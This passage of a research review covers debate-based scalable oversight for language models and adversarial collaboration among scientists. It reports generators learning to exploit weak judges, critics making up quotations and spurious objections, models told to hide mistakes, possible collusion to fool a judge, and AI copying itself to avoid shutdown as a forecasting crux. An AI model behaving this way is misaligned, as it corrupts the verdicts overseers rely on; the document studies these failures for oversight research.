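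Rewarding the critic for honesty did not solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained critics using the known answers. One critic was rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. Another was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The model could therefore often tell whether a solution was right but had difficulty convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too stubborn to change its first opinion.

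The critic in *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names one specific fault, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program will fail. An outside tool checks the fault, so the critic doesn't need to persuade a judge. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the tool confirms the fault and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing by inventing an objection. This is a better incentive where such a tool exists, but scalable oversight is mainly for tasks where nobody has one.

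### Does the critic have to learn?

Training a critic takes extra compute, and the critic may learn to mislead, so developers would prefer one that works without training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. Wu and colleagues found a possible reason. When they froze their critic, the share of its proposed tests that exposed real errors in programs fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, as the generator learned to avoid the faults the critic looked for. With a critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39%. However, the generator's final accuracy differed only slightly (92.1% against 93.3% on one programming benchmark).

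The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different conclusion in 2026 using best-of-*N*, a method that takes less compute because it doesn't involve training a model. The researchers generated many solutions and critiques with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. They used 28 questions involving programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Selecting solutions with the judge alone sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding a critic generally raised accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference.

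These results may not conflict. Best-of-*N* selects only from answers an untrained model already writes, separately for each question. A model in training can learn a trick on one question and reuse it on every other. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they trained on only a fifth of their problems. The generator's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematical skill it gained from verified answers. A frozen critic might therefore be enough against a generator that Arcadia Alignment has optimised one question at a time, but not against one that has learned a general way to get past the critic.

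### A weaker judge and a right of reply

To make the judge depend more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off its reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which left it seldom able to solve a problem on its own. They tested this judge without a critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the generator.

The generator learned to exploit the weaker judge sooner than the stronger one. The critic slowed this down, and the rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the generator became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and only a critic. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the stronger judge, presumably because the critic had already kept the judge's verdicts stable. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals in their experiments without training, and Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals helped with programming and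 puzzles but did harm in formal proofs.

Better verdicts are not proof that the participants argued more honestly. With the weaker judge, the critic often made up quotations or falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. The generator's rebuttals used capital letters and made accusations in return. But the judge focused more on the mathematics after a rebuttal, perhaps because it had to choose between two conflicting accounts of the same step.

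### Models told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told some generators to hide a subtle mistake that would make the final answer wrong. At first the generators followed the instruction, and their accuracy was much lower than usual. One revealed the instruction by writing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. After training, generators with this instruction reached about the same peak accuracy as the others, with or without a critic. The critic again helped keep the judge's verdicts reliable.

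Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to earn the reward than inventing a convincing mistake. With the weaker judge and no critic, the generator learned to ignore the instruction over about the first 20% of training, then began to exploit the judge.

In another run with the weaker judge, the researchers told the critic to mislead as well, by attacking right solutions and defending wrong ones. The generator's accuracy still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were worse. The reward can explain this too, since it was given only for rejections. That discouraged the critic from defending wrong solutions but gave it no reason to stop attacking right ones.

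The researchers call this a relatively mild stress test, because an instruction is easier to override than a learned tendency. A model already disposed to deceive its developers might not compete at all. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, so they see debate mainly as a way to prevent misalignment from developing during training.

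### Why the critic needed a word limit

All the successful runs limited the critic's visible comments to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic for exceeding the limit. Its private reasoning had no word limit. In preliminary runs with no limit on comments, they grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed.

The judge tended to favour longer criticism, whatever its merits. The critic also moved second, so it could tailor its objection to the solution, while the generator had to prepare for any objection. Once the judge rejects nearly everything, a correct solution gets hardly more reward than a wrong one, which probably explains why the generator stopped learning mathematics.

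A short word limit gives the critic less room to overwhelm the judge, but it doesn't make the critic honest. Some critics still used bold type and demanded a rejection, and those allowed 150 words were more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Even so, the generator's accuracy was similar across the three limits.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who makes the best possible case whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, because developers will use only the generator's first answer. Tolerating these lies is reasonable as long as the judge still rejects wrong solutions more often than right ones. They are less comfortable with the limit on the critic, which might also keep it from explaining a subtle flaw.

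*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study of a critic called CriticGPT, reported that critiques with more claims were more likely to identify a particular bug, but also more likely to include trivial or invented problems. A limit that removes false objections will therefore probably remove some true ones. Such a limit would be especially harmful if the generator produced an obfuscated argument, whose flaw is hard to find however long the critique is.

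Other designs can drift in the same way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in a prover–estimator game. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, even though the rules gave them good incentives in theory.

### More accurate solutions, less accurate verdicts

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a generator and critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Their generator became more accurate, but their critic learned to make the judge reject correct solutions by raising harsh, spurious objections. Debate training improved solutions in both experiments, but its effect on the judge differed.

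A generator can improve while its judge gets worse, because the generator's gain from being right depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, not on how often the judge accepts solutions overall. Suppose spurious objections lower *a* from 90% to 40% and *b* from 60% to 10%. A right solution still earns 0.30 more on average than a wrong one, but if 80% of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. The generator could still learn from this judge, but the judge's verdicts would be too inaccurate to rely on.

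Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. According to them, Wells's starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly, so the team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. This explanation is plausible because if 95% of solutions are right, a critic that must object can find a real error in only one out of 20 and has to make up errors in the other 19. With Kenton's harder problems, about one solution in four was still wrong at the peak.

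But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton's own critics took over on hard problems when they had no word limit. Wells's critics could write objections considerably longer than 150 words, so the limit may matter as much as the problems' difficulty. The critic's reward and the fact that it had the last word are less likely explanations, since both experiments shared them. The models and training methods also differed, and Wells's main results came from a single random seed. Running Wells's problems with Kenton's word limits would show how much each factor matters.

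### Training debaters with assigned sides

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters that could not choose their answers. Two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, debated QuALITY questions about a story the judge could not see. An earlier attempt to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate.

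The researchers trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Before this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The training addressed a problem in earlier consultancy experiments, where judges were too credulous.

Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Training consultants in the same way made the judge accept their answers more often (50% instead of 36%) but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

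By the end of training, the debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer, a drop that was only barely significant. The debaters' success with the original judge correlated almost perfectly with their success with a different judge, GPT-4o (0.98), but the correlation was much weaker for the consultants (0.51). This suggests that the consultants had partly learned what would persuade one particular judge.

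Assigning sides to the debaters may have protected this judge in a way that Kenton's and Wells's designs could not. Each debater defended right and wrong answers equally often, and the judge had to pick a side. A trick that works for either side mostly cancels out when both use it. When a critic always objects, the same trick moves every verdict toward rejection, and only the generator can counter it.

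The drawback is that assigned debaters never choose an answer, so they cannot learn to give better ones. Arnesen and colleagues measured whether training helped the judge, while Kenton and Wells could also measure whether it improved the solutions. Weak debaters and brief training may also partly explain the lack of exploitation in Arnesen's debates. A stronger model with more practice might have found tricks that work better for the wrong side, such as quoting the story out of context.

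## Adversarial collaboration between committed opponents

Scientists in a dispute can be as stubborn as assigned advocates, even though nobody has told them what to argue. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers on opposing sides agree on a test and record what each side expects it to show, often asking a neutral colleague to run it. Like Nemeth's sincere dissenters, they believe what they say, but they also have to decide in advance which results would count against them.

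The usual alternative is for each side to run its own experiments and publish critiques of the other's. Clark (2022), a psychologist who promotes adversarial collaboration, cites evidence that scientists' prior beliefs affect how they evaluate research, and that scholars adjust their methods and analyses to support the conclusions they prefer. Rivals who must agree on one method can't each pick the one that suits them. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, including Clark and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, make a similar case in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. They used AI to help opposing scientists with a test using an agreed method.

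### The dispute about Linda

The best-known early example concerns a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who campaigned against discrimination and nuclear power as a student. Most people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people make this mistake, called the conjunction effect, because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

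Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording caused the effect. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only people who are both. He had asked separate groups of students in Munich how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description. On average, they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". The effect disappeared with the clearer wording, "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", for which the average estimate was 125.

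Kahneman doubted that people had misread "and". He thought "who are" steered them toward the right answer, so he and Hertwig agreed on another phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that the effect would disappear with this wording, and Kahneman that it would remain. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reported three experiments. Each participant saw only one of the descriptions below and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. In two of the experiments, participants also judged unrelated filler categories, such as high school teachers.

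| Experiment | Filler categories | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, designed jointly | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman correctly predicted the result for the "and are" wording in the first experiment, and Hertwig did so in the second. Both had predicted that the effect would vanish with the "who are" wording in the first experiment, but it did not (34.6 against 24.6). Nobody had expected the result to depend on the filler categories.

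Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that fillers make people compare categories, but disagreed about what the comparison does. Kahneman thought it encouraged people to judge by resemblance, while a single category left them free to consider the wording. Hertwig replied that an experimenter could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. The results support Hertwig on where the change occurred. Between the second and third experiments, the estimate for bank tellers fell by seven points, while the estimate for "and are" rose by only one. But this doesn't refute Kahneman, because resemblance could lower the estimate for bank tellers when people compare them with categories that suit Linda better. The third experiment also used students from a different university.

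Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one factor, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions override judgement by resemblance. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a later preregistered replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, favoured Kahneman on the original question. According to the summary in FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, the replication found the conjunction effect again for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation. It found no effect for a second character, James, for whom the effect had appeared in two of the three original experiments.

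### Writing down what would change your mind

Mellers and colleagues wrote a protocol based on their experience. Before the first study, the participants identify results that would change their minds at least somewhat, and explain how they would interpret an unexpected outcome. The arbiter records these statements. The participants accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more. They also agree to write a joint article, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other withdraws. Everyone works to deadlines, because "delay is likely to breed discord".

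They presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already designed experiments together to settle a dispute of their own.

The extra experiment allows for a habit that Kahneman had noticed in himself. His 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* describes a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find within minutes a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she tested his theory. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit".

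His explanation is that people normally reason forward from a theory to its consequences. Before the experiment, they cannot see how their theory could produce the opponent's result, so they agree that it would count against them. Once they know the result, they can work backward to find a slight change in the theory that explains it. This is much easier, so they break their commitments in good faith.

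A written record shows readers which explanations came afterwards, though it can't prevent them. Cross-examination helped in a similar way in the physics debates run by Barnes and colleagues, because the debater had to say what a phrase meant before knowing how the opponent would attack it.

### Two theories of consciousness

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) used the method on a much larger scale in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Their group, the Cogitate Consortium, brought neutral researchers together with proponents of the two theories. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and proponents think this network lies mainly at the back of the brain's cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something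 when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. In this theory, the broadcast begins with a burst of activity called ignition, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important.

The proponents and the consortium preregistered the study's design, predictions and criteria for failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Of the participants, 120 had scans that track blood flow in the brain, 102 had scans that measure the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

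| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing added by the front: supported | At the front too: supported for the kind of image, mostly not for the direction it faced |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image: supported for the kind of image, not for its direction | A burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes: only the first occurred |
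| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience: not supported | The front with specialised visual areas, briefly: not supported by the registered measure, supported by an exploratory one |

Of the two main failures, the missing second burst is better established. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts in the registered analysis. Weak signals probably don't explain this, since the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when images appeared and other areas responded when they vanished. The evidence on synchrony at the back of the brain is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where integrated information theory predicted it, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

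Neither failure refutes a whole theory. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* classes all three predictions as quite peripheral, because they concern particular neural activity and so depend on further assumptions. A proponent can give up one of those assumptions and keep the core theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged this and, instead of announcing a winner, invited readers to weigh the evidence. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the study's more important lesson is about the measurements.

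### How the proponents responded

The project's rules required the theorists to take unwelcome results seriously. Before the results were out, Kahneman predicted in his lecture that they would break this commitment. He was partly right. In a discussion published with the paper, the proponents of integrated information theory acknowledged that the results did not support their prediction about synchrony, but they suggested that there were too few electrodes, that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, and that the neutral team had departed from the registered rules for selecting electrodes.

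The other side conceded less. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a reply in defence of the workspace theory, emphasises the burst after an image appears and treats it as a confirmed prediction. It gives the predicted window as 200 to 800 milliseconds, but the registered window was 300 to 500. It also argues that an experiment with only clearly visible images could not test the theory's central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. That may well be true, but the theory's proponents approved the design with this limitation.

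A follow-up study in monkeys and mice will test the theories again. Its plan, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), states that the workspace theory makes no strong prediction about what happens when an image vanishes. Yet in lecture slides from the same month, Dehaene (2026), the theory's leading proponent, still taught that ignition should occur "whenever we consciously perceive some piece of information". People presumably perceive that a blank screen has replaced an image, so it is hard to see why ignition should not occur then too.

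Some outsiders objected to the test. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, had reviewed the paper and complained that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau and others later wrote an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Joel Snyder, another critic, said that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Two opponents can agree on a test that distinguishes between their own theories but does little to distinguish either one from other theories.

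### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

An experiment can't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe later this century, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked people on opposing sides to look for earlier events that would change their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls in April and May 2023. The 11 members of the sceptical group were mostly superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The 11 members of the concerned group were all specialists in the subject, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

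| Median | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

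The concerned group's forecast fell by five percentage points, but many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart. They mostly agreed about whether very capable AI would arrive, but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

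The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. Concerned participants reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The disagreement over such arguments recalls the problem of obfuscated arguments in the physics debates. More argument is unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts long arguments, and the sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations.

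Participants therefore searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would be reassured if it was no. The groups' other best questions mostly differed, with the concerned group's about research on aligning AI and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI seeking power. Both groups had a strong crux in whether their own peers would change their minds, but near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not a strong crux for either.

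Even one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030. She would raise her forecast to 25% if it did and lower it to 15% if it did not. Her average future forecast is

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 15% = 20%,

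the same as her present one, as it must be if her forecasts are consistent. If a sceptic whose own forecast stays near zero also gives the ability a 50% chance, neither of them can expect the gap to shrink. If he gives it a 10% chance, he expects her to end up at 16% on average (0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 15%). A question can therefore be expected to close the gap only if the two sides disagree about its answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that different expectations for the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement about 2100.

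The project has limits as a study of why people disagree. Almost all the sceptics were generalists and all the concerned participants were specialists, so differences between the groups may reflect their occupations as well as their views on AI. The concerned group also spent less than half as much time on the project. The forecasts date from early 2023, and participants might give different ones now. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, which should show who was better at short-term forecasting, but it will be less clear how far to trust the same group's forecasts for 2100.

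### What a sincere opponent adds

An adversarial collaboration is meant to give onlookers better evidence. Unlike a test with an assigned advocate, it cannot measure how often they accept true and false claims, because nobody assigns the participants' positions at random and usually nobody knows the right answer.

The opponent improves the evidence by helping to design the experiments. Kahneman thought that theorists, without fully realising it, choose experiments likely to support their theories, whereas an opponent pushes for experiments that could embarrass them. In all three of his collaborations that involved experiments, both sides made predictions that failed. He came to see this as a good outcome, because the failures exposed weaknesses in both theories, even though neither side was likely to concede. An assigned debater also looks for weaknesses in the other side's case, but only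 after the experimenter has chosen the question, the evidence and the rules.

Since the participants seldom change their minds, the collaboration has to be judged by its effect on everyone else. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist outside the Cogitate team, told Zimmer that the best one could hope for was "that other people may change their minds". Kahneman gave an example from research on behavioural priming, such as the claim that thinking about old age makes people walk more slowly. Other laboratories failed to reproduce many of the results. Kahneman said that the original researchers never conceded, but graduate students learned not to stake their careers on the subject. The consciousness study has had no such clear effect so far, and Lau told Zimmer that it did not seem to have done anything to the theories. A survey of neuroscientists before and after the results would have been a better measure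 than personal impressions.

Oversight researchers already use parts of this method. Jones and colleagues distinguished their planned comparisons from their unplanned ones, which is one purpose of preregistration. Roger published odds on how open consultancy would perform, and Khan explained why he disagreed. To turn that exchange into an adversarial collaboration, the two would also have to agree on the models, the questions and what each possible result would mean.

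A joint test could also help explain why Kenton's and Wells's teams got conflicting results on training with a critic. A neutral team could train critics on Wells's easier problems with Kenton's word limit. If the easy problems caused the spurious objections in Wells's experiment, the critics should still learn to talk the judge out of right answers. If the length of the comments caused them, the critics mostly should not learn to do this. Both teams would have to commit to a prediction, and to what they would conclude if it failed, before training began.
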